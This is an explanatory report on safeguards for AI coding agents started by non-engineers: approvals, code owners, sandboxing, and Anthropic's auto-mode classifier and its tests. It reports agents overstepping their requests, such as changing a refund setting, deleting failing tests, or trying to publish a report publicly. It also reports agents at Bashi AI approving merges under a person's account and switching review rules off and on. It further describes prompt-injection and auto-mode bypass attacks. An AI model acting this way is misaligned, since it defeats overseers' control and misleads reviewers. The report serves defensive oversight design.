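When Copilot opens a pull request from a shared Slack or Teams conversation, it does so under its own identity. GitHub's *Integrating Copilot cloud agent with Teams* says these pull requests need one more approval than usual because no person counts as the author. In GitHub's (2026) example, a team that normally needs two approvals needs three. The extra approval is on by default, but only where the repository already requires at least one.

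The extra approval still doesn't guarantee that an engineer has looked at the change. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) describes an option that lets an AI review count as a required approval. It is off by default, and administrators can limit it to certain files. If the shop turned it on everywhere, a change that needed two approvals might get one from another support manager and one from Copilot. Requiring approval from a team of engineers would prevent this.

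Linear has another source of instructions, called agent guidance. A company writes it once for a team or the whole workspace, and Linear passes it to Copilot with every task. It can specify the default repository, the model and the branch. Changes to it don't need the code owners' approval because it is stored outside the repository, so the shop also has to control who can edit it in Linear.

GitHub lets companies set up automations in Jira, a widely used system for tracking work, that start Copilot when someone creates a ticket, moves it to another stage or adds a label, even if nobody mentions Copilot. GitHub says that only people with write access can trigger the agent, but doesn't explain whose access counts when an automation does so. If the shop's refund form created tickets automatically, a customer's complaint could become a coding task before any employee had read it. An automation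 that waits for an employee to add a particular label would be safer.

### What happened at epilot

epilot, which makes software for energy companies, gave non-engineers unusually wide access in 2026. Product managers, designers, customer support and other staff could use coding agents with 219 repositories. Kuosmanen, in *Our Entire Company Ships Code Now*, counted 629 merged pull requests in 60 days, of which 40 (6.4 percent) came from 11 non-engineers. One product manager was responsible for 13 of the 40. The work included translations and small interface changes, but also complete features that customers now use.

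epilot had limited the agents from the start. They ran in isolated environments under bot accounts with restricted rights, and couldn't reach customer data or production systems, the ones that serve real customers. People used them in public Slack channels, where engineers could intervene.

A few weeks in, a non-engineer with full push access bypassed the automated pipeline and put code into production without review. Kuosmanen reports that this did no damage, but considers that luck. Kuosmanen doesn't say whether the person meant to skip the review. Someone who has never worked in software may not know the review exists.

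The limits on epilot's agents couldn't prevent this, because the person had the excess permission. epilot responded by changing permissions so that non-engineers and agents can create pull requests, engineers review and merge them, and nobody can push directly to a protected branch. The company later added written rules about data and tools, but the new permissions are what prevent the same thing from happening again. Kuosmanen advises other companies to restrict merging and pushing before they give more people access.

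epilot keeps its code on GitLab, a competitor of GitHub. GitLab's *Require additional approvals for merge requests with AI-authored commits* is a proposal for stricter approval of agents' work, and it describes existing approval policies as treating all changes alike, whoever wrote them. A company that moves between the two services shouldn't assume that GitHub's special rules for agents come with it.

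The case shows that non-engineers can get real changes accepted, but it offers little evidence of how safe those changes were. Kuosmanen ran the project, and the article also advertises jobs at epilot. It doesn't report how many of the 40 changes needed major corrections or caused problems later. The unreviewed release may not be among the 40, since code pushed directly doesn't need a pull request.

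### Limiting damage that nobody notices

An isolated environment limits what an agent can damage while it works. GitHub creates a temporary one for each cloud task and destroys it afterwards, which would also remove any hidden scheduled job the agent had installed in it. For tasks that run on GitHub Actions, GitHub recommends the machines it hosts, because each task then gets a fresh one. A company that uses its own machines should also make them temporary, or one task could leave something behind for the next.

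Isolation matters even more if the manager runs an agent on their own laptop, which may have customer spreadsheets and logged-in accounts on it. In June 2026, GitHub introduced a local sandbox that restricts which files, network connections and system functions Copilot's commands can access (GitHub, 2026). Administrators can set the restrictions centrally, so the manager doesn't have to understand them.

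But an isolated environment can't make the finished code safe. The planted line that sends hidden copies of refund emails does nothing in a sandbox with no real customers, but it starts working after an engineer merges it and the shop releases it.

Credentials, the passwords and digital keys that let a program into a system, also need limits. A short-lived credential expires soon after the task, so a thief has little time to use it. Some older kinds last much longer, such as deploy keys, which each give access to one repository. GitHub warns that a deploy key keeps working for anyone who has a copy, even after they leave the organisation. A key leaked by an agent could still open the repository months later if nobody noticed the leak.

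A company that builds its own "start a task" button has to give it a credential that acts for a person, because GitHub's interface for starting tasks from other software accepts no other kind. With the more restricted type of access token, assigning Copilot to a ticket requires permission to read and write code, workflows, tickets and pull requests, according to GitHub. Anyone who steals the token gets all those rights, so the company should keep it on a server where neither the support manager nor the agent can read it.

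GitHub also stores Copilot's secrets separately from those for ordinary workflows. Copilot can't read the workflow secrets during its sessions, so an administrator can keep the release password among them and give Copilot only a test account. This separation helps only if nobody copies the release password into Copilot's secrets to fix an error quickly.

Spending limits stop an agent that keeps working without making progress, or a person who starts fifty tasks by accident. GitHub charges separately for AI use and cloud sandboxes, and administrators can set a budget for each. Setting up Cursor's *Microsoft Teams* integration, which also starts coding tasks from chat, includes turning on usage-based pricing, so a limit is worth setting there too. But a budget is a poor defence against harmful changes, because a change such as altering the refund setting from 3 to 10 costs almost nothing.

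### What the limits cost

These limits make agents less useful. An agent without access to customer data can correct the refund email, but it can't find out why a particular customer's refund hasn't arrived. The manager would probably rather have help with the missing refund. An engineer could prepare a copy of the relevant record with the personal details removed, but investigating a single refund by hand may be quicker.

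Strict isolation also causes failures that the manager can't fix. In NVIDIA's *Grant GitHub Push Access to a Sandboxed Agent*, the default network policy blocks an agent from sending code to GitHub, and the user has to diagnose the refusal and write a policy that allows the connection. The support manager would need an engineer for this, and a busy engineer may be tempted to allow every connection.

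Requiring more approvals makes changes take longer. If the shop already requires two, correcting one sentence through a shared Slack channel takes three, because GitHub adds one for Copilot. In a company with only three engineers, all of them would have to approve the correction. One careful review by an engineer who has time to read the change is probably worth more than three quick ones. The shop could require one engineer's approval in its ordinary rule and accept GitHub's extra one, which the manager might be able to give after checking the wording.

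Administrators must decide which repositories the agent may use, name the engineers who can approve changes, protect instruction files and check the network settings. Many defaults leave the final choice to repository administrators. GitHub's *Organization firewall settings for Copilot cloud agent* (2026) describes central firewall controls for organization administrators, but until they use them, repository administrators can turn off the firewall in their own repositories. Repository administrators can also stop requiring approval for workflows, so a company needs to tell them when they may do so.

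An organisation can save some of this work by writing one standard set of rules. The UK Health Security Agency's *Branch protection rules* requires pull requests, at least one approval, automated checks and a fresh approval after new changes. It makes code owners' approval optional, so a company where many non-specialists start tasks would need to add a rule about who can approve. Advice for teams of programmers can be looser. Microsoft's *How does GitHub organization and permissions work?* suggests that a small company might trust all members with write access by default. That may be reasonable while all the members are engineers, but adding the support team would let everyone in it approve code.

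Administrators also have to remove exceptions that are no longer needed. GitHub's *Configure Copilot coding agent as a bypass actor for rulesets* (2025) announced a way to exempt Copilot from selected rules, partly because Copilot couldn't sign its commits, the saved steps that make up a change. Copilot can now sign them, but a company that added the exemption in 2025 may still have it, and the support manager would have no reason to suspect that the agent had weaker rules than everyone else.

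## Independent review by someone who can read the change

A rule that requires an engineer's approval sends the refund change to someone who can read code. The rule doesn't ensure that the engineer reads the change, knows what the manager asked for, or feels free to reject it.

### What makes a review independent

A review is independent if the reviewer did not start the task, can understand the change, and can refuse it. To understand the change, the reviewer must also know its purpose, because nobody can tell from code alone whether the change is what the shop wanted.

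Suppose a second support manager reviews the refund email. They didn't start the task and can reject the change, but they can't read the diff any better than the first manager. Their approval may be useful for the wording, but the shop can't use it to judge the code.

An engineer who approves a change because the tests passed is a less obvious problem, because they seem like a suitable reviewer. They could understand the change but haven't read it, so they wouldn't notice if the agent had deleted a failing test. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 developers who used agents heavily, 12 of them at Microsoft. It found that this habit is common even among experienced people. Several treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct, and one said that test results are easier to review than code. Another had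 read every line of a feature written in Go, a programming language they had only just started using, but could say little more than that it looked right.

In the third case, an engineer reads every line but never learns what the manager asked for. They see a refund setting go from 3 to 10 in a pull request about refund times, and reasonably conclude that the manager wanted this change. If they had seen the manager's message, which mentions only the email, they would have asked why the setting changed.

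The reviewer must also be able to refuse a change in practice. A junior engineer who has the right to block a change may never use it if the chief executive started the task. The company can make refusal easier by having a senior engineer review such changes.

### What a recorded approval shows

Even when GitHub shows an engineer's approval, the engineer may not have given it. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) describes how this happened at Bashi AI, a London start-up where Manji is the technical lead. The company required a passing test and an approval from an account other than the author's. In the first two weeks of full enforcement, all 263 merges into the main code, excluding routine updates by a bot, met the rule. But in 71 of them (27 percent), the only valid approval came from a coding agent using Manji's account.

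Manji had made some of those decisions and had an agent pass them on, and had left others to agents. Nobody recorded which were which, and GitHub displayed all of them as ordinary approvals by the technical lead. In 57 of the 71 cases, the change carried a marker showing that an agent had worked on it. Manji's account could also edit the review rules, and before full enforcement began, agents repeatedly used that access to switch the rules off, merge changes and switch the rules back on.

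Manji recommends giving agents their own accounts, accepting approvals only from people, and letting only people change the rules. Bashi had not yet done this when the paper appeared. The refund shop's chat agent already has its own account, but the shop's engineers may also run agents on their laptops under their own names. The shop should therefore state what an approval means, for instance that the named engineer has personally read the diff.

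Conditional approvals are also risky. One of Bashi's engineers approved two changes on the condition that somebody first fixed a misleading figure. GitHub counted both as ordinary approvals, and Manji's account merged them without the fix. An engineer who thinks the refund email is fine "once the setting goes back to 3" should request changes, then approve once the setting is fixed.

### Matching the review to the risk

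Each required approval applies to one version of a change, so GitHub can cancel it when the agent adds something. At Bashi, this happened to a quarter of pull requests in under three weeks. Some cancellations were caused only by an update from the main code, and one engineer said approving again in those cases took almost no effort.

New work from the agent takes longer to review. The people Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed said they had to reread everything after each fix, because the agent might have changed other parts. The manager can help by putting all their corrections to the email in one message before the engineer starts reading.

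Some parts of the code need a particular reviewer, which the shop can require by naming code owners for those files. GitHub applies the rule to the files in the diff, so it works even if the manager described the task as a quick change of wording. The refund shop might divide its code like this:

| What the change touches | What could go wrong | Who should approve |
|---|---|---|
| Wording, images and translations | Customers get a false promise | One engineer, after the starter has confirmed the text |
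| Payments and refunds | The shop pays the wrong amount or the wrong person | An engineer who owns the payment code, using amounts that finance has confirmed |
| Login and customer data | One customer sees another's details | An engineer with security experience |
| Dependencies (outside code the software relies on) | The shop installs an attacker's code | An engineer who has checked where the code comes from and why the task needs it |
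| Release settings and workflows | Later changes reach customers unchecked | Two engineers, including one responsible for releases |

A weakness of this system is that its rules apply to files rather than to the effects of a change. The refund setting might sit in a general settings file alongside the colour of the shop's buttons. If nobody owns that file, the agent can change the timing of finance's alerts about late refunds without any payments engineer being asked to review it. The shop could move such settings into a separate file or give the general file an owner.

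Anthropic divides its own reviews in a similar way. In *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026), the two team members say that code owners still review critical changes by hand, while an AI reviewer handles many of the less important ones. The team began with people reviewing everything and took more than six months to reach this point. A company that has just let its support staff start tasks should probably also begin by having people review every change.

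### Amazon's disputed sign-off rule

Review rules can also depend on who made the change. In March 2026, the press reported that Amazon was introducing such a rule. Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, reportedly wrote that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to sign off on their AI-assisted changes (Rogelberg, 2026, *‘Proceed with caution’*, citing the Financial Times). A briefing note for a meeting about failures of Amazon's shopping site, seen by the Financial Times, listed AI-assisted changes among the factors in a "trend of incidents" (Ars Technica, 2026, *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes*).

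Amazon calls reports of new approval requirements "false". It says only one of the incidents involved an AI tool, and none involved AI-written code. In that case, an engineer followed bad advice that the tool had taken from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon adds that the Financial Times has corrected some of its original claims.

The press accounts don't fully agree with Amazon's. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, cites a Financial Times report that someone deleted the reference to AI-assisted changes before the meeting. Roytburg also cites internal documents, obtained by CNBC, in which Treadwell promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shop, so Amazon probably planned some extra checking. Treadwell may have proposed senior sign-off that Amazon never adopted. The public evidence doesn't settle this, so it doesn't justify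 citing Amazon as a company that requires senior sign-off.

The reported rule would be only a partial model for the refund shop because it applied to junior engineers, who can read code. If Amazon's account is right, the mistake came from an old wiki page, so a senior engineer might not have prevented the incident by reading a diff.

### What the starter should hand over

A reviewer's job is much easier if the person who started the agent explains the change. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 software practitioners in 31 countries about pull requests written largely by AI. Most did not reject such work on principle. They wanted a limited change, a reason for it that made sense for the project, and some evidence beyond automated tests. They also wanted somebody to answer questions and somebody to be responsible for the code after the merge. The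 survey recorded what reviewers said they wanted and did not observe them at work.

The support manager can supply most of this in a short note containing the original request, what should not change, and anything odd they saw:

> I asked the agent to change "three days" to "up to ten business days" in the refund email. Nothing else should change, including when finance hears about late refunds. I've checked the emails for full and partial refunds. The agent also mentioned a "refund period setting", and I don't know what that is.

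The manager should paste in their own request, because the agent's summary of it may repeat a misunderstanding. The last sentence of the note would direct an engineer to the altered setting, even though the manager doesn't understand it. A firewall warning or a question the agent asked partway through would be worth including for the same reason.

The note also gives the engineer something to compare the code with. Both of Bashi's engineers told Manji that their reviews had been most useful when they tested a change against something outside the diff, and that reading the diff alone had added little. One used extreme values, and the other ran a test repeatedly and found that it failed three times out of five, although it had passed in the automated system. The manager's acceptance checks, which include expected emails and balances, are well suited to this kind of testing.

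The manager can't take responsibility for the code after the merge. If the refund email breaks in March, an engineer will have to fix it, so before anyone approves the change, the company should decide which team will be responsible for it.

### How many defects could get past both people

The study of silent defects in Python tasks gives a rough idea of what a second person adds. Dissanayake and colleagues' beginners failed to resolve 83.3 percent of the defects, and their advanced programmers failed to resolve 42.9 percent. Suppose a beginner stands in for the manager and an advanced programmer for the engineer. If their misses are independent, meaning that a miss by one makes a miss by the other no more or less likely, the two rates can be multiplied:

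0.833 × 0.429 = 0.357, or about 36 percent.

The same sum for other combinations shows where most of the benefit comes from:

| Who checks the work | Defects that get through |
|---|---|
| One beginner | 83% |
| Two beginners | 69% |
| One advanced programmer | 43% |
| A beginner and an advanced programmer | 36% |
| Two advanced programmers | 18% |

The figure falls by more than half when an advanced programmer joins a beginner, but by only seven points when a beginner joins an advanced programmer.

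In practice, the manager's and the engineer's misses are unlikely to be independent. The two will tend to miss the same defects if they both rely on the same passing tests, or if some defects are hard for anyone to find. If the engineer would have found everything the manager finds, the manager's check adds nothing, and the share of defects that both miss rises to the engineer's own 43 percent. It could be even higher, because an engineer who looked only at the supplied checks would have missed every silent defect.

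The share of defects that get through could also fall to 26 percent, if the beginner found only defects that the advanced programmer missed. A support manager is more likely to find such defects than the study's beginners, who were less skilled at the same job. The manager should therefore concentrate on emails and balances and leave the settings and tests to the engineer.

These numbers are only illustrative because the groups were very small, with six beginners and seven advanced programmers. One fewer success among the advanced programmers would raise the 36 percent to about 42 percent. The participants were also finishing their own tasks, and a person reviewing someone else's change may do better or worse.

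### How people review agents' changes

Studies of real reviews mostly use public repositories, where the people who start agents are probably programmers. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) compared 1,059 agent pull requests with 953 human ones in five repositories from the first half of 2025. Maintainers merged 41 percent of the agent pull requests and 80 percent of the human ones. The difference arose before approval. Someone other than the author approved 35 percent of the agent pull requests and 53 percent of the human ones, but maintainers merged about 95 percent of the approved pull requests in both groups. Almost all the agent work came from one product, Devin, so other agents may do better.

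*Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) summarises earlier research in which maintainers merged larger agent changes less often. One of the main reasons for rejection was that reviewers abandoned the pull request. This is another reason for the manager to ask for a small change.

How thoroughly people review is harder to measure. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found no recorded review for 61 percent of 33,596 agent pull requests. AI systems alone had done 59 percent of the recorded reviews. People reviewed agents' work about as often as human work in the same repositories, with at least one person reviewing 30 percent of the agents' pull requests and 31 percent of the humans'. The comments differed more. About 26 percent of people's comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI agent, compared with 2 percent on humans'.

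People may also have become more careful. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that the share of merged agent pull requests without any human review fell from over 50 percent in mid-2025 to about 14 percent in early 2026, roughly the same as for human work. But in 40.1 percent of agent pull requests, the only person who examined the change was the developer who had started the agent. The comparable figure for human pull requests was 21.5 percent. Agarwal and colleagues point out that agents' work gets either more or less independent review than humans' work, depending on whether that developer counts as a reviewer. Developers who check a task they started themselves are not independent reviewers, so the 14 percent figure makes oversight look better than it is.

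Agarwal and colleagues also found that maintainers merged agents' pull requests several times faster, with less discussion for each changed line. By contrast, Rahman and colleagues cite a study in which people went through 11.8 percent more rounds of review for AI-generated code. A fast merge may mean that the change was simple or that nobody read it closely, and written comments aren't enough to tell which. One of Bashi's engineers approved eight related pull requests within ten minutes, each with a written review of at least 459 characters. The engineer told Manji that AI agents draft the reviews, and a person then checks the findings and decides what to post.

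### Who pays for the review

Engineers have to find time to review these changes. Hodgson (2025), in *Your CEO Should Not Be Slacking Your Coding Agent*, argues that anyone who gives an agent a task creates work for the team that owns the code, which has to review the result more carefully than a colleague's work. Hodgson adds that the person's request gets ahead of others waiting for the team's attention. Hodgson recommends that people outside the team send requests to its product manager, who can decide whether the work is worth doing and, if so, start an agent.

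Agents have improved a great deal since Hodgson wrote this in June 2025, so the complaint about poor code is weaker now. The argument about priorities still holds, because even a perfect change takes up an engineer's time when nobody needed it.

Companies that have opened access to non-engineers report useful work. At epilot, non-engineers contributed features that customers now use, but they accounted for fewer than five of the more than seventy changes merged across the company each week. One of Willison's interviewees at Anthropic describes handing an agent's first attempt to a designer to adjust and then to an engineer to finish. Anthropic's internal version of Claude Tag produces 65 percent of its product engineering team's merged pull requests, but the interview includes no figure for how many of those began with non-engineers.

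Neither company says how many hours its engineers spent reviewing this work, or how long the same changes would have taken if engineers had made them. Hodgson gives no figures either. Without that comparison, nobody can say whether opening access saves engineers time overall. That probably depends largely on what starters hand over. Rahman and colleagues call the explanation, testing and ownership that a reviewer has to supply when the starter hasn't "reviewability debt".

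A company can estimate the reviewing load before it gives staff access. If ten support staff each start two tasks a week and a careful review takes twenty minutes, an engineer will need nearly seven hours a week to review them. The company can't tell from the number of approvals whether the engineer has that time. Bashi's engineers had a median of 6.5 approvals each on days when they approved anything, but one of them left the line-by-line reading to agents.

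The refund shop could let support staff start tasks but have a product manager decide which ones engineers review first, which would meet Hodgson's objection about priorities. It could also limit how many changes may wait for review, and staff would have to stop starting tasks at that limit until the engineers catch up. Pushing the engineers to go faster would be a mistake, since Salerno and colleagues found that time pressure affects how closely practitioners check an agent's work.

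## Automated checks on actions and code

A careful review by an engineer takes time and comes after the agent has finished. Two kinds of automated check can run on every task and need no skill from the person who started the agent. An action classifier allows or blocks the agent's steps before they run, and an automated reviewer reads the finished pull request. In the refund task, the classifier might stop the agent from uploading customer records to an outside server, and the reviewer might flag that the diff changes a setting as well as an email.

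### How auto mode decides

According to Anthropic, recent versions of Claude Code start in auto mode by default on every plan, so a classifier replaces most permission prompts. Some of the people relying on it are not programmers. Vorwerck (2026) reports in *Running auto mode in production*, a post on Anthropic's blog, that the healthcare company Garner Health gave Claude Code to all 550 employees in every function. Anthropic documents auto mode for Claude Code, so the refund shop would have to ask whether its chat agent runs behind the same check.

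Claude Code checks each action in a fixed order. It first applies any rules that the company or the user has written, which can allow an action, forbid it or require the user's approval. It then allows nearly all actions that only read data, and most edits to files in the project folder. The rest, mainly typed commands and network connections, go to the classifier.

The change to the refund setting is an ordinary edit to a project file, so it would never reach the classifier. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* justifies this exemption on the grounds that people can review such edits later in the project's history. That is reasonable, but it means auto mode won't catch the mistake the manager is least able to see.

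The classifier receives the user's messages, the agent's commands and the repository's instruction file. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, which might lead it to a bad decision, or the output of commands, where hostile text usually arrives. When Anthropic included both the explanations and the output, the classifier did worse on a set of real overreaching actions. A drawback of including the instruction file is that a line planted there reaches both the agent and the classifier. However, according to Anthropic, Claude Code ignores auto mode settings stored in the repository so that nobody can secretly add a permission there.

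| How auto mode treats an action | Examples |
|---|---|
| Runs it without the classifier | Reading or editing files in the project folder |
| Normally allows it | Installing outside code that the project already lists, sending changes to the repository |
| Blocks it unless the user asked for exactly this | Releasing to customers, deleting files that existed before the task, merging a pull request that no person has approved, removing a security test |
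| Blocks it whatever the user says | Sending the company's code or passwords to an outside address |
| Never approves it automatically | Deleting the computer's most important folders, anything the company has marked "ask" |

These defaults change often. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, auto mode used to block all direct changes to a repository's main branch but now allows them. GitHub's own branch protection still applies, which is a good reason to set it up.

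A manager can tighten the check by writing an instruction in the conversation. If the manager writes "don't send customer data outside the company", the classifier rereads that message each time it checks an action and blocks actions that would break the instruction. The message can be lost when the software shortens a long conversation, so Anthropic recommends a written rule for anything that must never happen. Loosening the check is harder. "You can force-push" (overwrite a branch's history) doesn't permit a force-push unless the manager also names the branch. This protects against vague permission, but a manager could still paste in a sentence the agent suggested without understanding it.

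When the classifier blocks an action, the agent usually receives the name of the rule and looks for another way to do the job. The user gets a notification and can approve the action from a list. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and the ordinary permission prompts return. In a run with nobody to ask, the agent skips the blocked action and carries on.

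Anthropic uses a separate check for prompt injection. It scans web pages, files and command output before the agent reads them, and adds a warning if something looks like an attempt to take over the agent. The agent still reads the flagged text. To succeed, an attack must get past the scan, persuade the agent despite any warning, and produce an action that the classifier also accepts.

### What Anthropic's tests found

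The classifier first applies a quick filter that leans towards blocking, then reasons through any action the filter flags. In Anthropic's first tests, the filter alone wrongly blocked 8.5 percent of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff, while the two stages together wrongly blocked 0.4 percent. However, the second stage also let more overreach through. On 52 real cases, the filter alone missed 6.6 percent and the two stages together missed 17 percent.

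Anthropic published more evidence in August 2026, when it made auto mode the default. Besides the experiment with 1,053 paid testers, it examined real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded how much harm each session contained and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Anthropic found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. Harm counted as serious if it was at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database.

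These percentages are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on how many sessions the safety systems flagged. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, ten of them harmful, and the systems flagged all twenty harmful ones. If they flagged 160 sessions in total in manual mode and 420 in auto mode, the rates would be 6.3 and 2.4 percent, even though both modes were equally safe. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions it flagged in either mode.

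People also chose their own mode at the time. An engineer at the software company Gusto told Vorwerck that he switches out of auto mode when working on live infrastructure and checks each step by hand. If many people do this, manual sessions contain more dangerous work to begin with. The sample also covers only accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data. The gap appeared at every level of severity, so it is less likely to be a fluke, but that doesn't solve these problems.

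Outside testers produced the other two results. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, worked with Anthropic on a two-week pilot, inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic used some of these attacks to strengthen the classifier, and Apollo then tested it on others that Anthropic had not seen. On the unseen attacks, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, and missed about 2 percent of those the old version had caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12 to 7 percent. This combined figure is weaker evidence than the result on unseen attacks, because it includes attacks that Anthropic had used to improve the classifier.

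Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection in 72 scenarios, each run ten times. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. But without any check, only 0.09 percent succeeded on average against Anthropic's latest models. If that average covers the same three models, it amounts to about two successes in 2,160 attempts, so auto mode had almost no successful attacks to prevent. The test is more informative about OpenAI's Codex, where 19.03 percent of attacks succeeded with full access and 5.83 percent with an automatic reviewer. OpenAI released a new version of that reviewer shortly before Anthropic published the results.

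The lack of successes in 720 runs also doesn't prove that there is no risk. If the ten runs of each scenario tend to succeed or fail together, the test contains closer to 72 independent results than 720. A true success rate of 4 percent would then produce no successes about one time in twenty. Willison considers auto mode better than constant prompts but asked for more independent confirmation.

### Tests that went worse

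An independent test from April 2026 found far more misses. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 requests whose purpose was clear but whose limits were not. For example, a user might ask it to cancel "my stale job" on a system with several similarly named jobs, some belonging to other people. They then compared each action with a list of what the request authorised.

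Auto mode let through 81.0 percent of the unsafe actions, partly because the classifier doesn't review file edits, which made up 93 of the 253 actions. Among the 160 actions it did review, the classifier still missed 70.3 percent of the unsafe ones and wrongly blocked 31.9 percent of the safe ones. The agent completed 32.8 percent of tasks safely in auto mode and 29.7 percent when nothing checked its actions.

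Ji and colleagues stress that these rates aren't comparable with Anthropic's 17 percent, because their tests deliberately put permitted and forbidden targets side by side. Anthropic has also strengthened the classifier since April and moved it to a newer model, but file edits are still exempt. The test is relevant to the support manager because someone who doesn't know how a system works can easily leave the limits of a request unclear. More specific wording didn't reliably help. The classifier missed 80.8 percent of unsafe actions after the most explicit requests and 87.8 percent after the vaguest, with no steady trend in between.

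In August, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported an attack that got harmful code past auto mode, with a claimed success rate of 80 percent. Willison (2026), in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, reports that in a few runs Claude noticed the harmful program and tried to stop it, but auto mode blocked the attempt. Willison later added a correction because the attack relied on the agent's surroundings and never got the model to follow planted instructions. The attack therefore doesn't contradict Trajectory Labs' result, but their test didn't cover attacks of this kind.

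It is unclear whether Anthropic has fixed this. Anthropic has changed auto mode many times since August, and a company that relies on auto mode should ask about this attack specifically. Rehberger advises isolating unattended agents and limiting what they can reach, which applies whether or not the problem has been fixed.

A third test suggests why classifiers miss so much. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents 102 tasks in which the user asks the agent to run a tool that also destroys a file. Each task has a harmless version with the same request and command, so a check that reads only the text of the command can't tell the two apart. With auto mode on, 62.7 percent of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. The researchers had replaced Anthropic's classifier model with one from OpenAI, so the shipped version might do better or worse.

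They then replaced the classifier with their own system, Caper. It runs each command in an isolated copy of the project, records what changed and gives that record to a model, which keeps or undoes the result. Harm fell to 6.9 percent. In one task, the user asked for a routine database update, but the command also deleted three tables. Caper's record showed the database shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes, so the model blocked the command. The agent then made a backup and ran only the update.

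Caper took a median of 3.2 seconds per decision, which is fast enough for ordinary use. But it can't undo anything that leaves the isolated copy, such as a sent email, so it has to run with the network cut off. It also reviews only typed commands, so it too would miss a change to the refund setting if the agent made it with an ordinary file edit. Wu and colleagues haven't tested Caper against attackers who know how it works.

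### Who should decide after a block

When auto mode pauses after repeated blocks, the user has to make some of the hardest decisions in the session. An engineer may be able to make them, but the support manager would see a technical command that a model has just judged dangerous. In Yan's study, people outside software often approved overreach even when it was described plainly. According to Anthropic, since 30 October Claude Code has only let people approve an action from its list of blocked ones if they can read it in full, but the manager could read a whole command without understanding what it does.

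The simplest alternative is to refuse by default. On 6 November, Anthropic added a setting that denies any action that would otherwise wait for a permission prompt and lets the agent continue. Some legitimate work fails as a result. At a false alarm rate of 0.4 percent, a task with 50 checked actions has about an 18 percent chance of at least one wrong block, if the errors are independent. The agent usually tries something else. But in Ji and colleagues' riskier scenarios, auto mode blocked 34.8 percent of the safe actions, and at that rate an agent might never finish.

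Refusing an action works better when the agent is told why. With Caper, which explains each block, the agent safely completed 60.8 percent of the tasks with destructive tools, compared with 17.6 percent with no check. But an agent that looks for another way to finish a task can choose a worse one. In a case Anthropic describes, an upload to an internal drive failed and Claude tried to publish the report on a public website instead. Auto mode stopped it and prompted the user for instructions. A company that refuses actions by default therefore needs a check that also covers whatever the agent tries next.

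Sending blocked actions to an engineer lets someone who can understand them decide. Before auto mode existed, an engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, built a prototype that approved the routine 90 percent of actions and sent sensitive ones to a person through Slack. With auto mode, engineers could get few questions. Gusto found at least one block in roughly 10 percent of its sessions. At that rate, if the refund shop's ten support staff each started two tasks a week, about two tasks a week would need an engineer. But support staff might trigger more blocks than Gusto's users do, and a task blocked at six in the evening might wait until morning.

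An engineer can set this up with a script that Claude Code runs whenever the classifier blocks an action. Anthropic describes such scripts as a way to capture the exact action. The script could post the action and the manager's original request in the engineers' channel.

The manager still knows what they meant the agent to do, which the engineer does not. Anthropic's classifier is also weak at judging what the user meant. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, it had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. It would be useful to ask the manager, "The agent wants to delete last year's refund records. Did you ask for that?"

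If the manager answers no, the agent should stop. A yes settles only what the manager wanted, so an engineer should still decide whether the deletion is safe. The shop might divide the decisions like this:

| What the agent wants to do | Question for the manager | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Message a colleague | Do you want to send this text to this person? | The manager |
| Delete refund records | Did you ask for this? | An engineer, if the manager says yes |
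| Install outside code that the project doesn't use yet | None | An engineer |
| Send customer data to an unfamiliar address | None | Nobody; the system refuses and alerts an engineer |

The first row resembles the setup of Garner Health's platform engineering manager, who has set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. For high-stakes changes to live systems, Anthropic recommends that users review Claude's actions themselves. When the user is a support manager, an engineer has to do that review.

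This division is untested, and it depends on the question describing the action accurately. If the agent writes the question, it could describe "delete last year's refund records" as "tidy up old data". Basing the question on a record of observed effects, like Caper's, would be safer.

### Automated review of the finished change

An automated reviewer reads the whole diff, including the file edits that auto mode lets through. Anthropic offers several. It describes one as a cloud review in which several agents examine a pull request in parallel and criticise the findings. Another looks for security flaws and recommends fixes inside the pull request, according to *When AI Writes the Code, Anthropic Wants AI Guarding the Merge* (Smith, 2026).

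How much an AI reviewer catches depends heavily on what it has to find. Sun and colleagues asked agents about known security flaws in the agents' own code, and the agents recognised most of them. Yang, He and Zhou had AI reviewers look for anything a person might object to in instruction files, and the reviewers raised hardly any of the concerns that people had raised. Because the tests differed in this way, a company can't apply either figure to its own pull requests.

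It also needs to know the false alarm rate. Suppose 5 of every 100 pull requests contain a serious fault, and the reviewer catches 70 percent of those but also wrongly flags 10 percent of the good ones. The reviewer would produce about 13 warnings, of which only 3 or 4 would be real, and engineers would soon stop reading them. With a false alarm rate of 2 percent, about two thirds of the warnings would be real.

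The refund shop could use twins to measure both rates itself. An engineer would collect twenty old changes that caused problems, plus the corrected version of each, and run the reviewer on all forty. Twenty pairs would give only rough figures, but they would come from the shop's own code.

A reviewer built on the same model as the agent might overlook the same faults. Sun and colleagues' agents missed flaws in their own code, but this could be because of shared blind spots or because the flaws are hard for any model to find. Researchers could test this directly by giving the same faulty changes to reviewers built on the agent's model and to reviewers built on other models, then comparing what each missed.

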